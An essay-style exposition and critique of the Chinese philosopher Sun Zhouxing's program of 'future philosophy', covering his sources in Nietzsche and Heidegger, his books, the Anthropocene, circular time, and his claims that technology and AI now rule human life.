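# Sun Zhouxing's Future Philosophy

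## What Sun Zhouxing means by future philosophy

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴) is a Chinese philosopher at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and the best-known Chinese translator and editor of the German philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) and Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). Future philosophy (未来哲学) is Sun's name for a program set out in books, lectures and interviews since at least 2019. Sun argues that philosophers should now start from the human future under technology instead of the history of philosophy.

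Sun came to the program after decades of editing. Su Manyi (苏蔓薏, 2026), in *来自哲学与艺术的思考*, an interview for the business news outlet Yicai, credits Sun as chief editor of a Chinese Heidegger in 30 volumes and a Chinese Nietzsche in 14. Wang Qingjie was among the others who worked on the Heidegger, according to the biographical note in Wang Qingjie and Cao Qingchun (王庆节, 曹青春), *让哲学说汉语与“从中国来的哲学”的可能性*. In late 2020 Sun was a distinguished professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. By September 2022 Zhejiang University listed Sun as a professor in its School of Philosophy, working on German philosophy, art and technology. Sun now heads that university's institute for future philosophy. Sun also heads the university library, according to Sun, Li Nian and Wangxi Yuelong (孙, 李, 王奚, 2026) in *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？*. In 2018 Sun and Tang Chunshan, the chairman of a biomedical incubator in Shanghai, opened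 an art space inside the incubator and named it Benyou (本有), Sun's Chinese rendering of Heidegger's term *Ereignis*.

### What the program rejects and what it demands

According to Wang and Wang (2026) in *Interpreting Heidegger in China*, Sun's program starts from what he sees as a crisis of modernity with two linked parts, nihilism and the dominance of technology. He concludes that a civilization that has entered a technological age needs a new philosophy. Wang and Wang's account is friendly, and one of them works in Sun's own school at Zhejiang.

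Metaphysics here means the Western tradition that explains the changing world by something permanent behind it. Plato's Forms are the standard example, and the Christian God is another. Tang and Sluga's *The Critique of Timelessness and the Historicist Turn* describes the tradition's wider ambition as a search for universal truths that hold outside history. Moral values long drew their authority from the same source. Murder, for example, was wrong because God forbade it or because it violated the essence of a human being. Nihilism sets in when people stop believing in this permanent thing. They may still recite the highest inherited values, but those values no longer bind anyone.

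In a note introducing Hao Yichun (郝亿春, 2014), *马克思哲学之为“虚无主义”的来龙去脉*, Liu Senlin calls nihilism a problem that any large country with a deep tradition and a late start on modernization has to face. Germans raised it first, then Russians, and Chinese thinkers took it up at the start of the twentieth century. Sun shares the concern, and Wang and Wang report that Sun finds reflection on modernity especially urgent in China today.

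If metaphysics is over, as Sun holds, philosophers cannot go back to supplying permanent foundations. Many of them comment on earlier philosophers, but Sun rejects this too as a starting point for future philosophy. Sun instead gives it practical aims, telling Su in November 2026 that human beings have to plan their lives afresh and that the core of future philosophy and art is planning for long lives, creating new kinds of happiness and meeting spiritual needs. Sun gives the humanities the job of "designing ideas" (观念设计), and wants philosophers and artists to help rebuild the base of civilization so that technical experts do not do it alone.

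Taken together, these statements define future philosophy as thinking, after the end of metaphysics, about how people should live once technology has changed their bodies, minds and societies. This thinking has to come early enough to make a difference. According to Wang and Wang, Sun derived the program in the 2020 book from a change since the mid-nineteenth century in how people experience time and space, including a non-linear experience of time that Sun calls circular time. By late 2026, Sun's emphasis had moved to unemployment, leisure and longevity.

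Many Chinese philosophers would resist this turn. The 2018 Peking University commentary *回向传统,即面对未来之道?!* argues that the root answer to any present or future problem comes from tradition. In *中国哲学如何在场*, Zhang Rulun (张汝伦), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that original philosophy also requires thinking critically about the problems of one's own time. That thinking must be placed within the history of philosophy, Zhang adds, since otherwise it is simply made up.

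Zhang and Sun disagree less than they seem to. Sun takes the program's main ideas from Nietzsche and Heidegger, and he has edited 44 volumes of German philosophy, so he is hardly proposing that people stop reading it. They disagree about where to start. In the Peking commentary, the tradition already contains the answers, and the present is a reason to return to them. Sun starts with the questions that technology raises and keeps whatever in the tradition helps. His approach is defensible, but it still has to meet Zhang's test: anyone who claims that an old concept fits a new situation must show that the concept meant what the argument requires.

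### The books and their dates

The earliest dated text here is a June 2019 article written at Tongji, Sun (孙周兴, 2019), *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* ("Marx's Critique of Technology and the Future Society"). Its abstract does not use the name "future philosophy", but it contains the core idea that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are making both the human body and the human mind technical, and will soon produce a new form of human being and a new civilization. Sun is hopeful that this civilization may come close to the society Marx had in mind. The program is probably older than the article, because the 2020 book grew out of talks Sun had been giving around the country for several years.

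Sun later gathered the work into what Wang and Wang call the "Trilogy of the Philosophy of the Future". They list *The Prelude to Philosophy of the Future* first, without a date. Its title echoes the subtitle of Nietzsche's *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), "Prelude to a Philosophy of the Future".

*The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (人类世的哲学), a set of twelve lectures on "Technology and the Future", followed from the Commercial Press in November 2020. In *技术与未来是一道哲学难题*, a review for the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly*, Jiang Haofeng (姜浩峰) reports that Sun joked about having an "illness" of talking everywhere and admitted that he revised the manuscript only because he was bored at home during the pandemic.

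The third book, Sun's *积极生活的理由* (2023), or *The Reasons for an Active Life*, is shorter and more personal. Its seven essays, 218 pages in total, are about how to live when artificial intelligence, genetic technology and surveillance keep unsettling people's values. According to the catalogue summary, the remedy is Nietzsche's active nihilism, which means responding to the loss of old values with strength. The catalogue dates the book to December 2023, while Wang and Wang cite it as 2024.

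The series continues beyond the trilogy with Sun's *哲思的定力*, a collection of 28 articles and interviews. One of its four parts is on "the themes and mission of future philosophy". The trilogy may also still change, because Sun told Su in November 2026 that putting it in order was one of his two current jobs.

### The Anthropocene

The second book takes its title from geology. Geologists divide the present period, the Quaternary, into two epochs, the Pleistocene and the Holocene. The Holocene began about 11,700 years ago, when the last ice age ended. The Anthropocene would be a further epoch, defined by human influence on the Earth. Jiang reports that Sun warns against mixing up the Chinese words for a period (纪) and an epoch (世). Sun traces the idea of the Anthropocene to the geologist Aleksei Pavlov in 1922. *環境思想の再検討* (2019) traces the current debate to a proposal by the atmospheric chemist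 Paul Crutzen and others in 2000.

As evidence that the Earth has entered the Anthropocene, Sun lists:

- radioactive elements in the rock layers, from atomic explosions, nuclear power stations and above all leaking nuclear waste
- carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels
- concrete, plastics, aluminium and similar materials in enormous quantities
- the large-scale reshaping of the Earth's surface since industrialization
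- raised nitrogen levels, from fertilizer among other things
- the greenhouse effect

Radioactive fallout and plastic leave a layer that geologists can find and date, but the greenhouse effect is a process in the atmosphere, and it overlaps with the carbon dioxide already on the list. The items also begin at different times, as Sun acknowledges when he says that Pavlov could observe the carbon dioxide but not the fallout. An epoch needs one starting point, but the organizers of the Japanese symposium found scholars proposing dates from the time of hunter-gatherers to the nuclear age.

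In March 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences, which has final authority over the geological timescale, upheld a vote against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch. The Holocene therefore officially continues, but the term "Anthropocene" is still used outside stratigraphy. In January 2026 two earth scientists and the literary theorist Stefan Herbrechter discussed rival conceptions of the Anthropocene during a roundtable at Brock University in Canada. Herbrechter's *Anthropocene, Deep Time and Geological Posthumanism* (2026) argues for the posthumanist conception.

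Sun's argument survives the vote because it depends on the claim that human technology now acts on the scale of the whole planet, which the geologists did not vote on. On Jiang's reading, the 2020 book already treats "technology and the future" as an urgent question regardless of whether the present epoch is the Holocene or the Anthropocene. The decision does deprive Sun of some scientific authority, since a title like *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* suggests that science has certified a new age when it has not. The case for a break in human history therefore has to rest on what Sun says about technology.

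### Forecasting, futures studies and AI ethics

Sun's future philosophy asks what would make life worth living amid the social changes that technology brings. It takes those changes as given, whereas the American futurist Alvin Toffler set out to describe them. *The Reasons for an Active Life* is catalogued under futures studies (未来学), an understandable mistake because that field has a long and popular history in China. Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明, 2024), in *思想：走向未來的驅動力*, recalls a 1980 conference in Hefei that drew more than 500 people, and then a craze for Toffler, whose *The Third Wave* had a Chinese printing of 100,000 copies in 1983 and sold millions over the following years.

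Sociologists have also recently turned to the future. In *通往“未来”的社会学*, Wu Yuefei (吴越菲) argues that sociology should study how people experience the future and how it enters into social change. This approach treats the future as an object of research, whereas future philosophy makes recommendations.

AI ethics is closer to Sun's future philosophy but differs in its main concern. Sun's 2020 book cites *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, which raises three worries about artificial intelligence: that it may produce unintended results, that it may change human thinking and values while pursuing its goals, and that it may reach its goals without being able to explain how. Much of AI ethics deals with the first and third worries, which engineers and regulators can work on. Sun's subject is the second, the change in human thinking and values,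 which would continue even if every system did exactly what its makers intended.

Still, Sun does not fully separate future philosophy from forecasting. Planning for very long lives is pressing only if people are going to have them, and organizing general leisure is pressing only if machines take most of the work. Sun asserts both predictions with little qualification. If they fail, a good part of the 2026 agenda will address problems that don't exist, though the older diagnosis of nihilism doesn't depend on them.

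### Can philosophy come early?

Hegel gave the classic reason for doubting that philosophy can address the future. In the preface to the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), he describes philosophy as its own time grasped in thought and says it always arrives too late to tell the world how it ought to be. In his image, the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, flies only at dusk. He means that we can know what a form of life was only once it has run its course, and that until then anyone who claims to have its concept is guessing.

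Part of Sun's program passes this test. His claims that metaphysics has ended and that the older experience of time has dissolved may be wrong, but they look back over a century and a half. The tasks he sets look forward. He wants to design new kinds of happiness for a society in which no one has yet lived. The headline of Shanghai Observer's (上观新闻) July 2026 report on a lecture by Sun at Fudan, *AI时代认知外包，孙周兴：预感感知未来时，如何教和学？* (2026), refers to sensing the future by premonition (预感), which Hegel would not have counted as philosophy. Sun could answer that these tasks are proposals, and that people judge a proposal by trying it. That seems right, but it makes the claim more modest, because this half of future philosophy then offers designs for living and cannot also present them as insight into what the coming age essentially is.

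Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan, challenges Hegel more directly than Sun Zhouxing does. In *哲学AI*, he and two co-authors from Microsoft, Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi (孙, 贾, 张, 2026), complain that the philosophy of AI has trailed behind events since the 1950s, like Hegel's owl. Philosophers name something machines supposedly cannot do, engineers build a machine that does it, and the philosophers name something else. Intuitive judgment was one example until AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and artistic creation was another until image and music generators appeared. The three want philosophers to help design and train AI systems and to supply, in advance, the concepts those systems will need.

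Their best example is logic. Researchers who teach language models to reason step by step have drawn on propositional and predicate logic, and on catalogues of fallacies. This shows that philosophical work can be ready before a technology needs it. But the logicians were working on problems of their own, and their results happened to be useful later. That supports Zhang Rulun's respect for the history of philosophy at least as well as it supports designing concepts ahead of time. Deliberately anticipating a technology is harder. In February 2026 Sun Xiangchen and colleagues placed AI near the second of five stages, human-level reasoning, with innovation in a whole field as the fourth. On the day in November when Su interviewed Sun Zhouxing, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude.

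Sun Zhouxing and Sun Xiangchen both think philosophy must no longer lag behind events. Sun Xiangchen said on World Philosophy Day in November 2026 that AI has forced philosophy out of the back room and into the front line, as The Paper (澎湃新闻) reports in *与智者同行* (2026). Sun Xiangchen and colleagues develop concepts partly for the machines, which they want to treat as thinking partners, and regard drawing a line between humans and machines as a defensive habit. Sun Zhouxing develops his concepts for the people who have to live alongside the machines, and he still draws that line. In the Fudan lecture, Sun Zhouxing asked what AI will never be able to take over. His answer was Gödelian information, the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's term for information that is bound up with living tissue and cannot be digitized. By Sun Xiangchen and colleagues' argument, this is another limit for engineers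 to overcome.

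## What the program takes from Nietzsche and Heidegger

Nietzsche had already rejected Hegel's limit on what philosophers can do. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he lists Hegel and Kant among the "philosophical labourers", who put the values people already live by into clear formulas. Genuine philosophers, he writes, create values and legislate, using everything scholars have gathered about the past as a tool. Sun echoed the subtitle of *Beyond Good and Evil* in the title of his first book on future philosophy.

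Nietzsche expects these new philosophers to experiment, to reject the dogmatist's wish for their truth to be true for everyone, and to live at odds with their own time. He still expects scholarship from them, since a philosopher may need to have been a critic, a historian and a sceptic before creating anything. Sun's career fits that description well, since he spent decades editing before he turned to "designing ideas".

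According to Xue Jian (薛, 2023), in *『善悪の彼岸』における「宗教的なもの（Das religiöse Wesen）」の意味*, the "philosopher of the future" is the central concept of *Beyond Good and Evil*, and scholars still disagree about what it means. Xue finds both a religious and a philosophical side to the figure, and takes the philosophical side to be a contemplative life. On that reading, a philosopher of the future looks much less like a legislator, and Sun has less of a precedent. Stegmaier notes in *Nietzsche’s Orientation toward the Future* that Nietzsche thought readers might need a century or two to understand him.

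Sun departs from Nietzsche most sharply over happiness. Nietzsche contrasts the coming philosophers with reformers who want a green-pasture happiness for the herd, with safety, comfort and an easier life for everyone. He would have seen much of Sun's 2026 agenda, including its new kinds of happiness and general leisure, as happiness for the herd. Sun does share Nietzsche's worry about comfort, and told Su that people will need new spiritual support in an "age of long-lived boredom" (长生无聊时代). But he is planning for whole populations, whereas Nietzsche wrote for a few exceptional people.

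Ludwig Feuerbach, a former student of Hegel's, used the phrase "philosophy of the future" before Nietzsche's book did, in his *Principles of the Philosophy of the Future* (1843). According to EBSCO's *Principles of the Philosophy of the Future by Ludwig Feuerbach*, readers wanted a philosophy to replace Hegel's, and Feuerbach thought that philosophy had to escape abstraction. He put the embodied, sensing human being where theologians had put God. Sun also cares about embodied life, but Wang and Wang trace his program to Nietzsche and Heidegger and do not mention Feuerbach. It makes sense to keep the two apart, because Feuerbach still relied on an essence that all humans share, while Sun starts from a tradition that distrusts essences.

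### Essence and existence

Before building a chair, a carpenter can describe what a chair is by saying that it is a seat with a back for one person. That description gives the chair's essence. A particular chair's existence is the fact that it is standing in the kitchen.

In the two-volume *Nietzsche*, which Sun translated into Chinese, Heidegger divides Western metaphysics in the same way, into a line about essence and a line about existence. Plato is the obvious example of the first, because he held that a thing gets its being from its Form. Philosophers in the second line start from the individual thing or person that is actually there. Sun wrote about this second line in "Essence and Existence", a 2004 article in the journal *Chinese Social Sciences*, and he treats Heidegger as one of its leading figures. Heidegger said he had moved beyond both lines, but Wang and Wang think his work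 is clearly closer to existence. They add that a philosophy of existence can shrink into extreme subjectivism.

In *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (2020), Sun calls the philosophy of existence a precondition of future philosophy. Wang and Wang report that he has three of its features in mind: individualization, worldliness and creativity. Individualization means that nobody can live another person's life for them. Worldliness means that people always exist among particular things, tools and other people. Creativity means that they can make something new of their situation.

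The precondition matters because, if people become who they are by how they live, it is an open question how they should live with altered bodies. If human beings had a fixed essence, a technology that altered body and mind could only damage that essence or leave it alone, and philosophers would have nothing to design. Sun gave Su the example of an artwork staged during the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, in which a thousand performers covered themselves in clay and walked six kilometres through the city like zombies. He took the work as a protest against politics under the rule of technology, and as a question about where the individual now stands.

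Heidegger, however, counted both lines as metaphysics. When Jean-Paul Sartre declared that existence precedes essence, Heidegger replied in the *Letter on Humanism* (1947) that reversing a metaphysical statement only produces another metaphysical statement. He judged Marx by the same test and called his philosophy nihilism. Hao traces this verdict to the pairing of essence and existence in metaphysics, and objects that Marx should be judged as a thinker about practice. Sun believes that metaphysics is over, so he cannot simply move from one of its halves to the other. He can keep the three features as descriptions of how people live, without claiming anything about what being ultimately is. That is enough for his purpose, but it means he takes less from the tradition than the phrase "existential route in Western metaphysics" suggests.

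### Circular time and concrete space

Sun derives future philosophy from a change in how people experience time and space. In Wang and Wang's account the argument has four steps:

1. People used to experience time as a line and space as something abstract, and confidence in scientific progress went with the line.
2. Since the mid-nineteenth century, this experience of time has dissolved, and so has the confidence in progress.
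3. People now have a sense of time that does not run in a line, and a sense of space that is not abstract. Sun calls these circular time (圆性时间) and concrete space (实性空间).
4. Future philosophy originates in this change.

A family's New Year dinner shows the difference between the two kinds of time. On the calendar, this year's dinner is one point on a line, and last year's is gone. For the people at the table, the same dishes come round again, everybody notices the empty chair, and a daughter who realizes her grandmother may not be there next year finally asks for the recipe.

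A flat illustrates the difference between measured space and space as someone lives in it. On the floor plan every square metre is the same, so a buyer can compare flats by area. To the person who lives there, the desk by the window is close and the cupboard full of unpaid bills is far away, even if both are three steps from the bed.

Wu Guosheng (吴国盛, 2024), in *走向宇宙与安居大地*, gives abstract space a longer history, tracing the idea that the cosmos is the same everywhere to the late Middle Ages, when thinkers discovered that human knowledge is limited and tied to a viewpoint. Wu argues that people could not have set out for space without that idea. To remedy the loss of meaning that came with modernity, Wu proposes dwelling on the Earth again, which requires rediscovering the body, place and ecology. Sun and Wu discussed "venturing into the cosmos" and "dwelling on Earth" in Beijing in November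 2023, at an event described in the Berggruen Institute's *Rupture and Reconstruction*. Wu's account helps explain what lived space means, though it is not Sun's own.

Wang and Wang name three sources for the new experience of time, one of which is Nietzsche's eternal recurrence. In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche imagines a demon telling you that you will live your life again innumerable times, with every pain and joy in the same order, and asks whether you would curse the demon or bless it. The thought is a test of how you are living, whether or not the universe repeats. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a dwarf remarks that time is a circle, and Zarathustra scolds him for making things too easy. Zarathustra is concerned with the present moment, in which someone has to affirm the whole.

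The program also draws on the account of the future in Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger sees the future as the way a person already lives toward what they may become, and above all toward death, rather than as a row of moments that have not arrived yet. *Ecstatic Temporality* (2026), from the newsletter Critchley on Heidegger, describes the "to come" as opening onto what has been and releasing the present. This happens to the daughter at the dinner, when a future loss sends her back to her family's past and makes tonight the time to ask.

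The later Heidegger used "time-space" (*Zeit-Raum*) to mean the openness in which past, present and future reach one another, not a stretch of time that a clock could measure. He thought that measurable time and measurable space both come out of this openness, which is why Sun treats time and space together.

These sources fit together less neatly than the word "circular" implies. In Nietzsche's story of the demon, your life comes back forever, whereas in *Being and Time* you die once, and that gives the future its shape. Both views of time are non-linear, but only Nietzsche's is circular. The difference matters for Sun because he now wants to plan for very long lives. He seems to have been drawn to Heidegger's view in 2020, when, as Jiang reports, he argued that if humans became immortal through artificial intelligence, humanity would in effect have died out.

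Sun's date has some independent support. Ye Xiushan (叶秀山, 2014) argues in *欧洲哲学史上的时空关系* that European philosophers since Plato dissolved time into space so that a changing world would look orderly, and that only the nineteenth-century concept of the "moment" disturbed that order. Shang Jie (尚杰, 2014) also puts the break between the classical and the modern spirit in the middle of the nineteenth century.

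But Ye and Shang write about ideas, mostly those of philosophers, while Sun's claim is about human experience. Outside philosophy, linear time seems to have gained ground in the same decades. British railways began replacing local time with London time in 1840, and in 1884 delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to agree on a prime meridian. Most Europeans still believed in progress until at least 1914. The idea of circular time is also old. 藤貫裕 (2022) shows in *西洋と東洋の回帰的時間* that thinkers in both East and West have discussed recurring time since antiquity, and some Greeks imagined a "great year" after which everything would happen again exactly as before. So Sun's second step holds for a number of important philosophers, but he would need other evidence to extend it to everyone else.

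### Does technology bring the line back?

Sun's own account of technology moves steadily in one direction. In his 2019 article on Marx, he hopes that technology may bring humanity close to Marx's ideal society, which is a strongly linear view of history. Jiang reports that in the 2020 book, Sun describes metal coins standing in for goods, paper money for coins, and online payment for paper money, then asks whether human beings will become virtual next. He also placed the world of 2020 on the lowest of three levels of AI, with "strong" and "super" AI still to come. In November 2026 he told Su that AI will inevitably surpass humans in every respect unless people decide to stop it.

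Sun could reply that a sequence of inventions doesn't require faith in progress, since machines can get better every year while nobody believes any longer that life does. This is a good reply, and it fits his refusal to celebrate technology. It does not work for the 2019 article, however, where the sequence ends somewhere hopeful. It also forces a change in step two, because it implies that linear time has not dissolved. Linear time still orders the history of technology and everyone's working day, and has lost only its ability to give people's lives a purpose.

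In an interview with the media outlet Yitiao (一条), which dates from about 2024 and which Sina reposted in July 2026, Sun said that digital existence already has its own view of time, different from that of natural humans. But however people experience time online, the computers they use run on strict linear time. Processors keep their operations in step with a clock signal, and networks of them need closely synchronized clocks.

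### Technology as a way things show up

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1953 lecture, Heidegger argues that technology is a way of revealing things as resources. He calls this *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing", and considers the common view of technology as a set of tools correct but shallow. His example is a power station on the Rhine, which makes the river show up as a supplier of water pressure. The travel industry also makes the river a resource by offering it to tourists. Forests show up as timber and employees as human resources. Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, describes technology in this sense as a historical mode of disclosure, meaning a way in which things make sense to people during a certain period.

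Heidegger fears that people will lose the ability to see anything in another way. A safe, clean power station would not reduce this danger at all.

Sun keeps the claim that technology is more than a tool. He told Yitiao that it has become humanity's fate and that no force can resist it any more. In his view, worry alone is useless and cheering is naive. Wang and Wen (2026) draw a similar attitude from Heidegger, affirming and negating technology at the same time.

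Unlike Heidegger, Sun treats particular machines as important. According to Wang and Wen, the essence of technology stays the same however science and technology evolve. A language model would then be one more case of what Heidegger saw on the Rhine. Sun needs something to have changed, because his case for a new philosophy rests on artificial intelligence and biotechnology remaking human bodies and minds. This is a causal claim that evidence can support or undermine, but Heidegger's account of how things show up cannot establish it. Heidegger also said in a 1955 address that no group of statesmen, scientists or technicians could brake or direct the course of the atomic age. Sun's "unless we decide to stop it" leaves open a decision that Heidegger thought nobody could make, and that Sun himself seemed to rule out in the Yitiao interview.

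### Holding two sides together

Sun's method goes back to his doctoral dissertation. Wang and Wang report that he finds a habit of thinking in pairs underlying all of Heidegger's work, and that in *The Reasons for an Active Life* he recommends it as "non-identical thinking", a method he considers indispensable today. In Heidegger's essay on the artwork, for example, an artwork opens up a world of meaning and also rests on "earth", his term for the stone or paint that no interpretation exhausts. Heidegger leaves world and earth in conflict, rather than looking for a higher unity as Hegel would, because the artwork depends on that conflict.

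Sun treats human life under technology in the same way. People now exist both as bodies and inside computing systems, and he told Yitiao that they must adapt to this double existence. Zhaonong Wang, who co-wrote the *Kritike* article, refers to it in the title of a 2024 review of *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* in the journal *Eksistenz*, "Technological Domination and the Twofold of Human Existence".

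The method helps most where a quick choice between two attitudes would misdescribe someone's life. A person can, for example, depend on a phone and also resent it. The method helps much less with decisions. Sun asks whether he should support or oppose gene editing, which might lengthen lives or do uncontrollable damage to the human gene pool. A legislature has to permit the procedure, forbid it or set conditions, and it cannot choose among these just by recognizing that both sides are real.

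In 2026 Sun began to express the point through the number three. At Fudan he said that humans should move from a binary to a ternary system, as Sun, Li and Wangxi report. In November he told Su that yes and no are often not enough, because there is also "I don't know", and that binary is not naturally the best base for a civilization.

Sun has an arithmetical case for ternary over binary. Writing a number *N* in base *b* takes about ln *N* / ln *b* digits, and each digit needs *b* possible states. If we measure the hardware required by digits times states, it is proportional to *b* / ln *b*, which is about 2.89 for base two and 2.73 for base three. Soviet engineers built a working ternary computer, the Setun, in 1958. But a binary machine can express anything a ternary machine can, and ordinary databases already handle "unknown" as a third value on binary hardware. Sun's example also supports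 only a third value meaning "I don't know", while non-identical thinking requires one meaning "both". Someone who doesn't know whether a bridge will hold lacks evidence, whereas someone who says that humans are both embodied and digital is claiming to know something about them.

### Can Heidegger support a program?

Like Sun, Michailowski looks to Heidegger for a philosophy of the future, arguing in *In der Welt der selbstfahrenden Autos* that Heidegger's thinking about technology belongs to one. The kind of future thinking Heidegger had in mind poses a difficulty. According to Chen Jiaying (陳嘉映), in *未來之思的臆測*, Heidegger regarded his own thought as a transition, after the end of metaphysics and before the next age had begun. The thinking to come would be restrained in style and would not set out to describe an object or talk "about" anything.

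Heidegger's position leaves little room for designing. In a 1966 interview with *Der Spiegel*, he said that philosophy could not directly change the state of the world, and that thinkers could at most prepare a readiness. Someone who tries to produce new kinds of happiness for a population with long lives and no jobs is treating happiness as one more thing to plan and supply, much as the builders of a power station, in Heidegger's example, treat a river as a source of power.

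Sun uses Heidegger mainly to diagnose the age, and uses Nietzsche's idea of philosophers who legislate new values to justify acting on that diagnosis, which Heidegger does not support. The two are hard to combine. In the volumes on Nietzsche that Sun translated, Heidegger argues that Nietzsche completed metaphysics rather than escaping it, and that the will to power, which posits values for the sake of its own growth, is the metaphysics of the technological age. If Heidegger is right, creating new values is part of the problem Sun wants to solve. Sun can reject that reading of Nietzsche, as many scholars do, and keep the rest of Heidegger's diagnosis. He would then have to show that the diagnosis holds without it, since Heidegger relies on that reading in his history of metaphysics from Plato to modern technology.

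## The claim that technology now rules human life

By technological rule (技术统治) Sun means that technology, and no longer religion, philosophy or politics, sets the terms of human life. He has made the case in pieces over seven years. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Artificial intelligence and biotechnology are making the human body and mind less natural (2019).
2. No remaining force can resist technology (about 2024).
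3. AI will surpass humans in both body and intellect (November 2026).
4. The civilization of natural humans (自然人类), people as they were before technology remade them, therefore gives way to one in which people live both embodied and digital lives (about 2024).

The Yitiao interview, the source for the second premise and the conclusion, almost certainly took place in 2024. The interviewer treats the video generator Sora, which OpenAI first showed in February 2024, as a recent marvel. The interviewer also cites a McKinsey report from "last year" on automating 60 to 70 percent of work, and McKinsey published those figures in June 2023. The date of Sina's repost is misleading because it makes it seem that Sun called technology irresistible only months before he spoke of stopping AI.

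### Body and mind become less natural

In the 2019 article on Marx, Sun treats becoming technical and becoming non-natural as the same thing, which leaves unclear what he counts as natural. His natural humans used technology, since he credits them with the civilization of the past 2,500 years, which had ploughs, writing and printing. No human has ever lived without technology, because human ancestors were cooking and making stone tools long before our species appeared.

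He therefore needs to distinguish between kinds of technology. For the body, a plausible difference is that older tools changed what people did with the bodies they inherited, while gene editing can change what they inherit. The biophysicist He Jiankui made such a change in 2018 by editing the embryos of twin girls. Very few people have done so since, and the gene therapies that doctors now give for sickle-cell disease alter the patient's blood cells without changing the genes their children inherit. For the mind, I see only a difference of degree.

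The change has still been quick. Sun told Su that people spent 0.01 percent of their time online in 1981 and more than 60 percent in 2024. In 2024 surveys, the average internet user spent under seven hours a day online, or about 40 percent of waking life, so Sun's second figure is too high. His earlier estimate to Yitiao, that phones take up a third of daily life, is closer.

Shanghai Observer summarizes Sun's 2026 lecture at Fudan under the heading of "cognitive outsourcing", and warns that handing thought to machines extends human abilities but shrinks the brain. It offers no evidence of literal shrinkage. It is easier to believe that people lose practice at thinking. For example, a driver who always follows the satnav may never learn the streets.

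This premise is not enough to support the 2019 article's hope of approaching Marx's ideal society. Marx held that workers under capitalism are alienated because they sell their labour and what they make belongs to someone else. Sun connects that criticism with Marx's criticism of technology. But Marx also observed in *Capital* that a machine that could shorten the working day tends to lengthen it when its owner wants full use of the investment. Whether technology frees anyone depends on who owns it, and changes to human bodies and minds do not determine ownership.

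### Can anything resist technology?

The second premise is false if it is about each particular technology. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years. Sun more likely means technology as a whole, which he described to Yitiao as something like an autonomous system. He said nobody can tell who is driving it, whether Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang or Bill Gates. He expected artists who sue over AI copies of their style to fail, partly because they would not find a "subject" to hold responsible.

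Authors can identify and sue AI companies. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit authors had brought over pirated copies of their books. Sun may still be right about style, which copyright law generally doesn't protect.

Resistance also slows technology without stopping it. In *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察*, a study of life with human-enhancing technology, Wei Meng and Ma Delin (魏蒙, 马得林, 2026) report that taxi drivers in Beijing and Wuhan repeatedly joined forces against driverless taxis. Driverless services have spread to more cities since Wei and Ma submitted the paper in May 2025, roughly as Sun would predict.

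Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong, objects to speaking of "technology" in the singular. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) argues that there are many "cosmotechnics", ways in which a culture joins its picture of the cosmos to its morality through making things. An acupuncturist and a surgeon, for example, use different tools and have different ideas of what a body is. If Hui is right, the technology that has spread across the planet is one kind among several, and future technology could develop in different directions.

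Three years later, Hui (2020), in *For a Planetary Thinking*, recalled the historian Arnold Toynbee's account of how East Asia came to accept European technology. In the sixteenth century, East Asians turned Europeans away because the Europeans brought their religion as well as their machines. In the nineteenth, they accepted the machines alone, as a neutral force they could master with their own thought. Hui considers this a mistake that people can repeat whenever they treat technology as neutral and universal.

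This argument only partly succeeds against Sun. It shows that the claim "no other technology is possible" would need a proof that nobody has given. But Sun's premise is about power, and Hui concedes much of that point, writing that modern technology has changed non-European countries so deeply that there is hardly any way back. Hui also does not work out the new design practices. Meanwhile, American and Chinese companies build their AI models in much the same way.

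One of Hui's own examples is stronger evidence against the premise. A food-delivery rider risks a traffic accident because the platform's software will penalize a late order. Managers chose the deadline and the penalty, even though the software appears to be in control. In 2021 Chinese regulators told the platforms to stop using the strictest algorithmic times as their standard for riders. However well the platforms complied, politicians were setting terms for the technology, which by Sun's definition they no longer do.

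### From "weak" AI to an inevitable overtaking

Sun's warnings about AI have grown stronger since 2020. In his book that year he still considered it "weak", able to do only particular tasks, though Jiang reports that he also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that machines would end humanity within a century. In about 2024 he told Yitiao that natural humans faced a risk of annihilation. He also endorsed a prediction that AI would replace 80 percent of jobs, saying that this would certainly happen, though he didn't know when. In November 2026 he told Su that AI would inevitably overtake humans unless we decide to stop it.

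The evidence Sun gave Su only partly explains the change. His most striking example, a move by the Go program AlphaGo, dates from March 2016, more than four years before the book in which he called AI weak. The newer evidence was a show of AI-assisted oil paintings, directed by Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University, with a database of 600,000 pictures. Sun thought the paintings were still immature, but judged that the machine had nearly mastered brushwork and could combine Western single-point perspective with the shifting viewpoints of Chinese painting.

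The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced on the day of the interview is much stronger support for the claim about intellect. For the body, Sun offers little more than a prediction that machines will replace manual work. Excavators surpassed human muscles long ago, but paintings and proofs are not evidence of whether robots will match a nurse's manual skill.

The word "unless" is also hard to reconcile with the second premise, because if people can decide to stop AI, at least one force can still resist technology. Sun may have changed his mind between 2024 and 2026. Or he may think the decision is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, which would fit with his remark to Su that nothing can be done about the overtaking. In that case, "unless" does not qualify "inevitable" in practice. He could also mean that no outside power, such as a church or a university, can hold technology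 back, but that the people who build it still could.

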